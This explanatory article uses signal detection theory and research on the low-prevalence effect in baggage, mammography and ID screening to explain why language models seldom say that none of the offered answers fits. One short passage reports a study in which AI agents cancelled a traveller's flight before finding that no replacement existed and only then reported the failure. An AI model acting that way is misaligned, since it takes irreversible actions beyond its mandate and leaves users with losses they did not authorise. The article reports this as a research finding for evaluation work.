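# How the rarity of no-answer cases affects whether AI systems say that nothing fits

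## What does it mean to say that nothing fits, and how is willingness to say it measured?

People who search for rare things miss many of them. Airport screeners look for weapons in luggage that almost never holds one, and radiologists look for tumours in scans that are mostly healthy. Experiments show that people miss a larger share of targets as targets become scarcer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. For large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, the rare case is instead the one with nothing to find. Developers train and test them mostly on questions that have an answer, and on lists of options or tools that contain the right one. When nothing on the list is right, the correct response is to say so, but models often pick something anyway. Rarity may explain both failures, but whether it does depends on what people and models do when they report the rarer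 thing, which psychologists have had a way of measuring since the 1950s.

Here is an example of each kind of decision. A screener looks at an X-ray of a suitcase and must report "weapon" or "clear". A model is told that a zoo has 15 toucans and 60 parrots, and must give the ratio of toucans to parrots. It can choose 1:3, 3:1, 4:1 or 1:5, or reply that none of these is correct. The last reply is right, because the ratio is 1:4.

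The toucan question comes from a mathematics test that Kim and Jung (2026) adapted in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* by deleting the marked answer from each question. This sometimes leaves another right answer in the list. The toucan question originally had ten options, including 15:60, which is the same ratio as the marked answer. Kim and Jung therefore dropped the question, along with 118 others out of 1,237 that had a doubtful marked answer or a second defensible option.

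A baggage screener's rarer report is that a target item is present, while a model's is that a correct answer is missing. If they went by the odds alone, the screener would pass every suitcase and the model would always pick an option. Both tasks therefore raise the question of how readily an observer reports the rarer category.

A no-answer case is a question, option list, document or tool list that offers or supports no right answer. Declining means indicating in any way that nothing fits, such as choosing "none of the above", saying "I don't know" or making no tool call. A model gives a false answer if it answers in a no-answer case, and it over-declines if it declines when a right answer was available. Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of cases that belong to a given category, such as the share of suitcases that contain a weapon.

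### Nothing fits, don't know, won't

A model that picks 1:3 may have failed to work out the ratio, or may have worked it out and chosen a nearby option anyway. To separate these possibilities, Kim and Jung gave each model the intact questions three times and counted false answers only on questions the model got right every time. They also tested two instructions, one to abstain if unsure and another to abstain if none of the choices was correct. On the questions it could reliably solve, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini gave false answers 48.2% of the time under the first instruction and 27.6% under the second. Google's Gemini-3.0-Flash did so 32.5% and 9.1% of the time.

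The gap makes sense because someone who has computed 1:4 and cannot find it on the list is not unsure. Their confidence in 1:4 justifies rejecting the list. "I don't know" and "nothing fits" both count as declining, since either avoids a false answer, but "nothing fits" is a claim about the options rather than about the person answering. An instruction about uncertainty therefore reaches only some of the cases in which a model should decline. Part of the improvement may have a simpler explanation, since only the second wording reveals that a list might contain no right answer.

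An earlier test of the same kind, in *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), gave a model credit for either saying that no option was right or supplying the missing answer. That seems fair, because a model that replies "1:4" to the toucan question has rejected the listed options as surely as one that replies "none of these".

Refusing a harmful request is different from saying that nothing fits, although researchers often use the same name for both. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention to include both expressions of uncertainty and refusals on grounds of harm. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) divides refusals into cases where the model cannot answer and cases where it should not. The wording of a reply may not show which kind it is. A model asked for an invented person's phone number should decline because there is no such number, but if the person is real and the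 number is private, it should decline to protect them.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 matched sets of prompts on this pattern, each with controls that a model should answer, and examined the internal activity of six models. Moving from an answerable prompt to an unanswerable one shifted that activity in much the same direction as moving from a harmless prompt to a harmful one. The cosine similarity of the two shifts peaked between 0.70 and 0.79, where 1 would mean identical directions. A classifier trained to detect unanswerable prompts was only 58 to 63% accurate on harmful ones, where guessing would give 50%, while one trained on harmful prompts was 80 to 86% accurate on unanswerable ones. The two kinds of refusal only partly overlap, so the total number of refusals can rise for reasons unrelated to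 recognising a no-answer case. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), which tests models on questions that an image cannot settle, accordingly reports refusals based on missing evidence separately from the total.

When a model acts through software, judging whether it declined requires checking its actions as well as its words. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw models cancel a traveller's flight, find that no suitable replacement existed, and only then report that the rebooking had failed. For tasks that change something in the world, they count a model as abstaining only if it does not take the critical action and either openly refuses or asks for clarification.

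### Sensitivity and criterion

A screener who misses half of the weapons may have poor eyesight, or may see well but report a weapon only when nearly certain. The miss rate alone cannot distinguish between the two. Signal detection theory, which grew out of statistical decision theory, measures the ability to detect a weapon separately from the willingness to report one.

The theory assumes that each case is either signal or noise, and that it gives the observer evidence that can be summed up in one number. The number varies from case to case but tends to be higher for signals. The observer reports a signal whenever the number passes a threshold. Throughout, the signal is the target in human screening and the no-answer case in models, which gives the following outcomes.

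| Outcome | Screener | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | reports a weapon that is there | declines in a no-answer case |
| Miss | passes a bag with a weapon | gives a false answer |
| False alarm | flags a harmless bag | over-declines |
| Correct rejection | passes a harmless bag | answers when a right answer is available |

The last cell, correct rejection, can include wrong answers. If the right option is on the list and the model chooses another, the response still counts as a correct rejection here, because the model was right not to say that nothing fits.

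Let H be the hit rate, the share of signals that the observer reports, and FA the false-alarm rate, the share of noise cases that the observer reports as signals. The function z turns a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, in standard deviations: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. Then

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The first quantity, sensitivity, is the distance between the average evidence for signals and for noise. It measures how well the observer tells the two apart. The second, the criterion (c), is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. When c is zero, the observer favors neither response. When c is positive, the observer is biased against reporting the signal, as when a screener tends not to report weapons or a model tends not to say that nothing fits.

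Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of an observer with 47 hits on 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms on 60 noise trials. The rates are 0.783 and 0.35, and their z values are 0.784 and −0.385, so d' is 1.17. By the formula above, c is −0.20, a slight lean towards reporting a signal. Landy measures the threshold from the average of the noise and gets 0.385; subtracting half of d' gives the same −0.20. These measures can't be calculated when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. This happens with a model that never declines, and the usual fix is to add half a trial to every cell of the table.

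Measuring willingness to decline requires both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, but many tests supply only one. Kim and Jung let models abstain only on questions whose right option had been removed. On intact questions, the models had to choose an option. Their experiment therefore yields a hit rate for declining but no false-alarm rate, and a model that declined whenever it could would have got a perfect score. Liu and colleagues guard against this by pairing each of 263 tasks with a near-identical one in which a single change makes acting wrong. A model gets credit for a pair only if it acts on the first task and abstains on the second, so a model that always acts or always abstains scores zero.

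Comparing both rates can reveal differences between models that look equally good. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, compared two small models on a test of when to call a software tool. The models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, told the cases apart about equally well, with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. Dong and colleagues treat acting as the signal. If the signal is instead a case for holding back, sensitivity stays the same but c changes sign, so gemma-2-9b's c of +0.78 becomes −0.78.

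They also warn that c depends on the mix of examples in a test, which makes it risky to compare across benchmarks. For example, if the average evidence is 0 for answerable questions and 2 for no-answer cases, and the threshold is 1, then d' is 2, c is 0, and the model declines in 84% of no-answer cases. If these are replaced with near-miss cases, in which the wrong options closely resemble a right answer, their average evidence might be only 1. With the same threshold, the model over-declines as often as before, but it declines in only half of the no-answer cases and c rises to 0.5. The higher c would make the model look more reluctant to decline, although only the difficulty of the test had changed.

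It is also unclear how well the theory's bell curves describe a language model. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three models on factual questions, using the probability a model assigned to its own answer as evidence that the answer was correct. This evidence was more spread out for correct answers than for wrong ones, whereas the formulas above assume equal spread. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, changed both sensitivity and criterion, although one might expect it to change only the criterion. Cacioli's task was judging answers rather than declining to answer, so the result does not carry over directly. Still, it is a reason to treat d' and c as summaries of behaviour that may not correspond to a threshold inside the model.

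### The best criterion for given odds and costs

Reluctance need not be a mistake. Suppose an observer has evidence x, and wants to lose as little as possible on average. Staying silent risks a miss, reporting risks a false alarm, and the observer should report when

P(signal | x) × cost of a miss > P(noise | x) × cost of a false alarm

where each cost is the difference in value between the right report and the wrong one. Bayes' rule splits the odds of a signal given x into how much likelier x is under signal than under noise (the likelihood ratio) and how common signals were to begin with. The rule then becomes: report when the likelihood ratio exceeds

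β = [P(noise) / P(signal)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

For two normal curves of equal spread, centred at −d'/2 and +d'/2, the likelihood ratio at x is e raised to the power d'x. The best threshold is the point at which this equals β, so

c = ln(β) / d'

ln(β) = ln[P(noise) / P(signal)] + ln[cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024) give the same result in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* and conclude that a criterion is optimal only for a stated goal. Given the same evidence, an observer who wants to be right as often as possible should behave differently from one who wants to avoid disasters.

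If half of all bags hold a weapon and both errors are equally bad, the best c for an observer with d' = 2 is 0, and the observer misses 16% of weapons. At 5% prevalence, the odds are 19 to 1 against a weapon, so the best c rises to ln(19)/2, about 1.47. The observer then misses 68% of weapons and flags under 1% of harmless bags. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the two logarithms cancel and the best c returns to 0. The table gives other combinations.

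| d' | Prevalence | Cost of a miss (false alarm = 1) | Best c | Signals missed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 5% | 1 | 1.47 | 68% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 5% | 19 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 1% | 1 | 2.30 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 5% | 1 | 2.94 | 99% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 5% | 1 | 0.98 | 30% | 0.7% |

Missing two thirds of all weapons is optimal if the goal is to make the fewest errors. Of 1,000 bags, 50 hold a weapon. At c = 1.47 the observer misses 34 of these and wrongly flags about 6 harmless bags, which makes 40 errors. At c = 0 the misses fall to 8, but the false alarms rise to about 151. The second result is better only if misses matter more than false alarms, as they plainly do in an airport. Real prevalence is also lower than the 5% in this example. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put it well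 below 1% for cancer screening and baggage checks. As Landy points out, low prevalence favors flagging fewer bags, while the seriousness of a miss favors flagging more. The last rows of the table show that poor sensitivity makes the problem worse, because an observer with weak evidence does best to rely almost entirely on prevalence.

Landy reports that people usually shift their criterion in the direction the formula prescribes, but not far enough. Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009), in *Homo economicus in visual search*, varied the frequency of targets and the rewards for finding them, and concluded that people do maximise expected reward if one allows for their non-linear perception of reward.

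Kim and Jung's study allows a rough check of how penalties affect models' willingness to abstain. It raised the stated penalty for a false answer from half a point to two points, with four points for a correct answer and none for abstaining. An ideal observer with d' = 2 that began with 28% false answers would cut them to about 10%. GPT-4.1-mini went from 27.8% to 26.6%, on questions it could reliably solve. Telling a model the penalty for an error evidently does little to move its threshold for answering. If something else has set that threshold, training is the most plausible candidate.

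Suppose that one training question in 20 has no answer and that training penalises both kinds of error equally. (The scoring of declined answers often makes the penalties unequal, and the formula weights the errors accordingly.) A model with d' = 2 that learns to make the fewest errors will settle at c = 1.47. If it is then used to search a company's documents, where half of the questions have no answer, it will be just as able to tell the cases apart, but its criterion will still be set for the training mix. It will give false answers to 68% of the no-answer questions. It will decide correctly whether to decline 66% of the time, compared with 84% if its criterion were 0.

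Conversely, a model that learned c = 0 on an even mix would decline too often if nearly all of its users' questions had answers. If 50 of every 1,000 questions had no answer, it would correctly decline 42 of them, but it would also decline about 151 questions that it could have answered.

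## Why do people miss targets that are rare?

People miss many rare targets, as an observer trying only to minimise errors would, but this similarity does not show why people miss them. They may require more evidence before reporting a rare target, or they may be bored, hasty or careless when pressing keys. Language models do not get bored or press the wrong key, so a change in the evidence required is the explanation that could most easily apply to both people and models.

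### From tools to suitcases

Research on vigilance had already shown that people overlook infrequent signals when radiologists began writing about the effects of rarity, which they were doing by the 1980s. But Wolfe (2016) points out in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that the signals in vigilance experiments appeared only briefly, whereas a mammogram or an image of a suitcase stays on the screen until the person reading it chooses to move on. It was therefore unclear whether people would still miss rare targets when they could look for as long as they liked.

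In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers with no special training to look for tools in cluttered displays, whose overlapping shapes imitated X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays held one. When one display in a hundred held a tool, they missed 30%, according to Fleck and Mitroff (2007) in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Experiments like this need many trials to produce even a few misses. Wolfe recalls collecting 2,000 trials in which targets were rare. If 1% of those trials held a tool, there would be only 20 tools, and a 30% miss rate would mean six misses.

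Two years later, in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz, Van Wert and colleagues (2007) had people search simulated baggage X-rays for guns and knives. Misses rose considerably when prevalence fell from 50% to 2%. Using signal detection analysis, the researchers attributed most of the rise to a higher criterion. Wolfe reports that in the tool search, too, false alarms fell as misses rose, which is what happens when the criterion rises and sensitivity stays the same.

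Fleck and Mitroff's replication gives enough detail to check this. Ten of their volunteers searched for tools among toys, clothes, birds, fruit and vegetables, at three levels of prevalence. The last two columns of the table give sensitivity (d') and criterion (c), calculated from the group's average rates.

| Displays with a tool | Tools missed | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
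| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 0.99 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.37 |

Misses tripled while sensitivity stayed the same. The exact match in sensitivity is partly luck, since the false-alarm rates rest on about seven, four and six errors in the whole group, but the direction of the shift in criterion is clear. For an observer this good, the best criterion should rise by just over 1 when prevalence falls from 50% to 2%, whatever fixed weight the observer gives to a miss. The volunteers' criterion rose by 0.78, so they adjusted to the odds, though not quite as much as would have been best. They did so even though the experimenters had warned them not to slip into answering "absent" automatically.

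### What 29 publications show together

Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low prevalence (between 1 and 30%) and a medium one (40 to 60%). Most of the low values were between 2 and 5%.

Hedges' g puts different experiments on one scale by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of people's scores. For the criterion, g was −1.80. It is negative because the criterion was lower at medium prevalence, so people were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare. If criteria follow a normal curve, the average person searching for rare targets is more reluctant than about 96% of people searching for targets at medium prevalence.

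The 95% confidence interval for that average runs from −2.14 to −1.46. A new experiment's result could fall well outside it because the tasks differ, and Caruso and colleagues put the likely range for such a result at −3.50 to −0.10. A new study might therefore find a very large shift or almost none, but would be unlikely to find a shift in the opposite direction.

For sensitivity, the average effect was g = 0.13, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.37. Since the interval includes zero, there is no reliable evidence that rarity makes people worse on average at telling targets from harmless objects. Sensitivity could still change in either direction in particular tasks, since the likely range for a new study is −0.66 to 0.92.

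Caruso and colleagues also found two features of experiments that go with larger criterion shifts. One was trial-level feedback, in which people learn after each decision whether it was right. The shift was 0.97 standard deviations larger in studies that gave this feedback than in studies that gave none. A likely reason is that when targets are rare, nearly all of the feedback confirms that "absent" was correct. The interval around this estimate is wide, from 0.08 to 1.86, so the true difference could be negligible or about twice as large. The studies also differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than experiments that vary feedback directly.

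A wider gap between the two prevalences was also associated with a larger shift, by 0.054 standard deviations per percentage point. The gaps ranged from 25 to 48 points, so on this estimate the widest would produce a shift about 1.2 standard deviations larger than the narrowest. This suggests that people adjust by degrees to how common targets are, rather than switching into a separate state of mind when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues had predicted both results, which makes the results more credible. But they ran 24 such tests, and chance alone would make about one of them significant at the usual 5% level.

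The average shift may be too high. Small studies found larger shifts than big ones, a pattern that arises when small studies are published only if their results are striking. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments are a likelier cause. They also left out more than half of roughly 140 eligible comparisons because the original papers did not report enough data. It would take very many unpublished studies that found no shift to cancel one of this size, so its direction is well supported, but −1.80 should be taken as a sign that the shift is large, not as a precise estimate.

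### Giving up early and failing to recognise

A criterion calculated from people's answers does not show what they did before answering. Someone searching a suitcase has to decide whether each object is a weapon and when to stop looking. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) proposed that each decision has its own threshold and that rarity moves both. The identification threshold is the amount of evidence a person needs before calling an object a target. The quitting threshold is how long the person searches before answering "absent".

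To test this, they varied prevalence in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. According to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010), the criterion and the time people took to answer "absent" followed the wave, but sensitivity and the time taken to answer "present" did not. Only the "absent" answers sped up when targets were rare, as one would expect if people were giving up sooner. If they had merely been hurrying, both kinds of answer should have sped up.

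Other evidence also suggests that people miss rare targets partly because they answer too quickly. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people responded 231 milliseconds faster on the trials leading up to a missed tool than on those leading up to a tool they found. But haste cannot be the only cause, because people still missed many targets when Wolfe's team slowed them down by penalizing very fast answers.

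Early quitting also can't explain the drop in false alarms in the table above. When prevalence fell from 50% to 2%, the share of tools found fell by about a quarter, but the false-alarm rate fell by more than 90%. A person who inspects a quarter fewer objects should have about a quarter fewer chances to mistake a harmless one for a tool. Even allowing for the tiny number of errors, something else seems to have changed, and a higher identification threshold would explain the larger drop.

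Eye tracking can separate the two thresholds more directly, by showing whether a person ever looked at the target. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect in dynamic search* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) reports that in an experiment by Peltier and Becker with 10% prevalence, people never looked at the target in 76% of the misses. In the other 24%, they looked straight at it and still did not report it. The paper also reports that when targets were rare, people spent less time on each harmless object and more time on each target. Peltier and Becker explained this with a model in which evidence about an object builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries, "target" or "distractor". Rarity moves the starting point closer to "distractor", so people dismiss harmless objects quickly but take longer to recognize a target, and sometimes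 mistake it for a distractor.

Such failures to recognise a target are the human error closest to a model's false answer, because both are wrong conclusions drawn from the relevant evidence. They may also be more common outside the laboratory. Older eye-tracking studies of radiologists reading flat images, which Wolfe summarises, sorted misses into three groups of roughly equal size: the reader never looked at the abnormality, looked at it for less than about half a second, or looked at it for longer and still missed it. About two thirds of misses therefore came after the reader had looked in the right place, compared with a quarter in Peltier and Becker's experiment. The radiology studies did not vary prevalence, so they don't show how much of the error is due to rarity.

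### Slips of the finger

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many people who missed a tool had actually seen it. After pressing "absent" dozens of times in a row, a person may press it again before they can stop themselves. To test this, they gave ten more volunteers a key that reversed the previous answer.

Before corrections, this group missed 8% of the tools at 50% prevalence, 19% at 10% and 27% at 2%, much like the group without the key. After corrections, it missed 4%, 10% and 10%. People used the key almost entirely to fix misses. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence has no effect on errors when people can correct their responses, and that low prevalence may not be a general cause of missed targets.

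The experiment shows that many of the misses were slips. It also reveals a weakness in the evidence for a criterion shift, because habitual key presses produce the same pattern. When "absent" is nearly always right, slips cause misses but hardly ever false alarms. The formulas therefore give a higher criterion whether a person was reluctant to say "present" or pressed "absent" out of habit.

The claim that prevalence had no effect goes further than the data. The corrected miss rate still more than doubled, from 4 to 10%, and an experiment with ten people and 20 rare tools each can easily fail to detect a real difference. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) replied with *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*, and the title states their result. Caruso and colleagues note that the 2009 study's methods closely resembled those of the 2007 baggage experiments,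 apart from the lack of trial-level feedback. A tool among toys is obvious once seen, so the searcher knows at once that "absent" was wrong, but a searcher who misses a half-hidden knife in an X-ray of a packed bag may never realise that there was anything to correct.

### Searches with nothing to quit

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues designed a task in which people never had to decide when to quit searching a display and had no "absent" key to press out of habit. Online volunteers watched 24 shapes drift across the screen for 24 minutes, with a new shape entering each time an old one left. The shapes were lopsided Ls, and the target was a T or a proper L. Volunteers pressed a key only when they saw the target. A comparison group searched still displays, each of which stayed up for six seconds regardless of what they pressed.

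The effect of rarity did not detectably shrink in the moving version, as it should have if people miss most rare targets because they stop looking too soon. Averaged over moving and still displays, volunteers found 48.4% of targets when a target appeared in 40% of the six-second periods, and 43.5% when one appeared in 10%.

In a second experiment, the volunteers all looked for both Ts and Ls, with one letter appearing four times as often as the other. Half of all periods contained a target, so nobody had a reason to search less thoroughly overall. They still found a smaller share of the rare letters (36.8%) than of the common ones (41.4%).

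Becker and colleagues suggest that rarity affects search before a person examines any item closely. In their account, the visual system first assigns each item a level of activation based on how much it stands out and how closely it resembles the target, and people closely examine only the items above a threshold. If rarity raises that threshold, people may never closely examine a rare target, even in a task that does not let them quit. This would explain why people so often miss targets they have not looked at, without assuming that they give up early. But Becker and colleagues did not track eye movements in these experiments, so the proposal is an inference from what the other explanations fail to account for.

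The differences were also small. Five percentage points is far less than the 23 between common and rare tools in 2005, although the contrast in prevalence, 40% versus 10%, was also much milder. With an effect this small, the experiments could have failed to detect a moderate difference between moving and still displays. In the first experiment, false alarms did not detectably fall when targets were rarer, although they should have if people were simply demanding more evidence. The results show that the effect can occur without early quitting or habitually pressing the "absent" key. Both may still contribute when the task allows them, and in the still displays people answered "absent" about a quarter of a second sooner when targets were rare.

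### Wandering minds

A newer explanation is that people searching for rare targets stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a T among Ls, with a target on either 10% or 50% of 1,420 trials. After a quarter of the trials, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else.

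On trials with a target, people in the low-prevalence group reported more mind wandering, and people whose minds had wandered missed the target more often. When the researchers compared statistical models of these answers, a model that included mind wandering but not prevalence fitted best, by a factor of 8 to 10 over models that included both. Taken literally, this would mean that rarity has no effect of its own on whether people notice a target.

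Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity increases misses largely, but not entirely, through mind wandering. The margins between their leading models were small, and in another analysis they found a direct effect of prevalence alongside that of mind wandering.

Even that may be too much, because mind wandering and rare targets affect errors and response times differently. In their data, people whose minds had wandered made more misses and more false alarms, and took longer to answer "absent", whereas people searching for rare targets make fewer false alarms and answer "absent" sooner. Inattention should also reduce sensitivity, which barely changes in the meta-analysis. And it cannot easily explain Becker's second experiment, in which the same people missed the rarer letter more often within the same session. Mind wandering probably adds to the misses in long, dull searches, but the shift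 in criterion must have another cause.

### Radiologists, smear readers and airport officers

Professionals have training and far more at stake than volunteers, so rarity might not affect them. This is hard to test because it requires thousands of cases, which a radiologist reads over a year rather than an afternoon. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) therefore added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months, with the radiologists' consent. In North American screening, only three or four women in a thousand have cancer, and the added cases barely changed that prevalence. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, so half the cases they saw showed cancer.

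The readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session, according to a trade report, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. False alarms were somewhat less frequent in the clinic, as expected if the readers' criterion had shifted. Other research estimates that ordinary screening misses 20 to 30% of cancers, and Wolfe suggests that rarity might account for perhaps half of those misses.

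That estimate assumes that the clinic and the session differed only in prevalence, but they also differed in how much harm a false alarm could do. In the clinic, a radiologist who flags a healthy woman causes her worry and further tests, while in the session a false alarm had no consequences for anyone. Less harmful false alarms also lower the best criterion, so they may account for some of the 18-point difference.

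Wolfe reports similar effects in cytologists, who read cervical smears, and in newly trained airport officers. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes how the officers searched five sets of X-rayed bags for guns, knives and bombs. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth, where the officers were better at spotting them. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since they had already searched three sets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that drivers are also more likely to miss road hazards when hazards are rare.

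Weapons at airports are much rarer than the targets in any of these experiments. Becker and colleagues cite a figure of one gun reported per 116,394 screenings. Mitroff and Biggs got closer to this rarity by analysing a game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Thirty of the items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted them in only 27% of the cases where they appeared. For items that appeared more than 1% of the time, the rate was 92%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The players were not professionals, and they had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, so unfamiliarity may explain some of this gap.

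In the meta-analysis, the criterion shifts of radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from those of novices. Expertise may well improve sensitivity, but there is no good evidence that it reduces the criterion shift caused by rarity.

Some early radiology studies nevertheless found little or no effect. In the best known, Gur, Rockette and colleagues (2003) reported that prevalence did not significantly affect how accurately readers detected disease. Fleck and Mitroff took this as support for their own explanation. They argued that radiologists should rarely press a key out of habit, because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 images a day. The volunteers in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment made 1,400 decisions at under three seconds each. The mammography study counts against that argument, because radiologists working in their own clinic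 missed far more cancers than they did in the test session.

The older result may not conflict with the newer ones. Researchers often score radiologists by the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms at every threshold. Like d', this area stays the same when only the criterion moves, so a radiologist could miss many more cancers in the clinic and still get the same score.

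## What changes when targets are common, or when nobody is told which answers were right?

Most of the experiments so far tested whether people still report targets when targets are rare. A model that must say that nothing fits is more like someone who finds a target in almost every display and must occasionally report that there isn't one. Models also get corrections during training but usually not in use, whereas many of the volunteers learned after every decision whether they had been right. It therefore matters whether rarity has the same effect when empty displays are rare, and what happens to the criterion when feedback stops.

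### When almost every bag holds a weapon

According to the formula for the best criterion, very common targets should cause as much trouble as very rare ones. If 98% of bags hold a weapon and both errors are equally bad, an observer with d' = 2 makes the fewest errors at c = −1.95, which means reporting a weapon in 83% of the harmless bags. These false alarms correspond to a model's false answers, since in both cases the observer reports finding something that isn't there.

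Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, tested people at 98% prevalence in a simulated baggage search. "Present" answers came no faster than usual, even though they were nearly always right, while the rare "absent" answers became much slower. This suggests that people don't miss rare targets simply because they rush the more common answer. False alarms also rose, and the criterion moved towards reporting a weapon. In Scientific American's *Tumors and concealed weapons beware*, Wolfe compares searching for common targets to foraging: "If you know berries are there, you keep looking until you find them."

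Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Target-present guessing as a function of target prevalence and accumulated information*, studied how such false alarms arise. They had 39 students search displays of 24 shapes for a T among lopsided Ls, and told them after each answer whether it was right. Some displays vanished after the student's gaze had settled on five or ten points, and others stayed until the student answered. The table gives the share of empty displays in which students reported a T.

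| Displays with a target | Vanished after 5 fixations | Vanished after 10 fixations | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6% | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 34% | 22% | 6% |
| 90% | 68% | 61% | 23% |

Few people would mistake an L for a T, so most of these errors were probably guesses by students who had not found a T but expected one in the part of the display they had not examined. The bottom row is imprecise because at 90% prevalence each student saw only three empty displays, about one under each limit.

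How good were the guesses? Suppose someone has checked k of the 24 shapes without finding the T, and that p is the prevalence. The chance that the display contains a T is then

p(24 − k) / (24 − pk)

With no limit, students at 90% prevalence checked about 13 shapes on average. By this formula, the chance of a T after 13 fruitless checks is still about 80%, so a student going by the odds should have reported one. Students reported a T in only 23% of the empty displays, so they were much less willing to guess than the odds justified. Peltier and Becker concluded that the guesses came close to ideal, but their calculation omits the formula's denominator, and that omission lowers the ideal figure to 42%. They do suggest a good reason for holding back. People tend to look first at the shapes most likely to be the target, so a fruitless start is stronger evidence of an empty display than the formula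 assumes.

People also guess when they have an incentive to show what they found. Peltier and Becker describe an experiment from *Prevalence-Based Decisions Undermine Visual Search* (2013) in which volunteers looked for an X among other letters and earned bonus points for clicking on it. They could also answer "present" without clicking on the X, which earned no bonus. They often did this, and more so when 96% of displays held an X than when half did. A model does something similar when it picks an option it hasn't recognised as right because the list ought to contain a right answer.

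In *Long-term memory and visual working memory targets exhibit distinct sensitivity and criterion*, Collins and Schmidt (2026) had people search for real-world objects rather than letters, and again found more false alarms at 90% prevalence than at 10%. The increase was larger when people searched for something they had just seen in a picture than when they had memorised the targets beforehand.

### An ID that belongs to someone else

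A multiple-choice exam comes even closer to a model's task when the right answer is "none of the above". Educational researchers have studied this option extensively, and their work suggests that it better measures what students know. But to show that students avoid the option because it is seldom right, an experiment would have to vary how often it is right. Psychologists have run such experiments on identity checks.

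An officer comparing a traveller's face with a photo ID has one candidate to consider. It is nearly always the right one, but the officer must occasionally reject it. The signal here is a mismatch, so accepting someone else's ID counts as a miss. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that Papesh and Goldinger found people missed nearly half of the mismatches when 10% of the pairs were mismatched, and a quarter when 50% were.

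The volunteers could take as long as they liked. According to *You shall not pass* (Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues, 2020), the errors persisted even when Papesh and colleagues warned volunteers after wrong decisions, told them to deliberate and let them reconsider. Accidental responses are therefore an unlikely cause. People also have less opportunity to quit early when comparing two faces than when searching a packed suitcase, although Papesh and colleagues suspect that people stop comparing features too soon.

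In the first of three experiments by Weatherford and colleagues, 91 students compared pairs of photographs, and the two photographs in each matching pair were taken on the same day. When only 20% of the pairs were mismatched, the students became more reluctant to report a mismatch, but their sensitivity did not detectably change. The later experiments used photographs taken at least six months or a year apart, which makes matching pairs harder to recognise, and cut the share of mismatches to 10%. Students then also became worse at telling the two kinds of pair apart when mismatches were rare. On difficult material, rarity may therefore reduce sensitivity as well as shift the criterion.

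Experience does not seem to help people detect rare targets. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals, reports that they too fail to detect rare fake IDs.

The evidence is mixed. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites two studies that found no significant difference in performance between rare and frequent mismatches. Weatherford and colleagues point out that in the face-matching experiments that found no effect, nobody told the volunteers after each decision whether it was right.

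### Turning the feedback off

Without feedback, people can shift in the opposite direction. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed volunteers one dot at a time, in a colour between blue and purple, and asked whether it was blue. During the experiment, the share of dots that came from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. As blue dots became scarce, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue. They also saw threat in more neutral faces when threatening faces became rare, and judged more research proposals unethical when unethical ones became rare. Levari and colleagues called this widening of a category as its members become rarer "prevalence-induced concept change".

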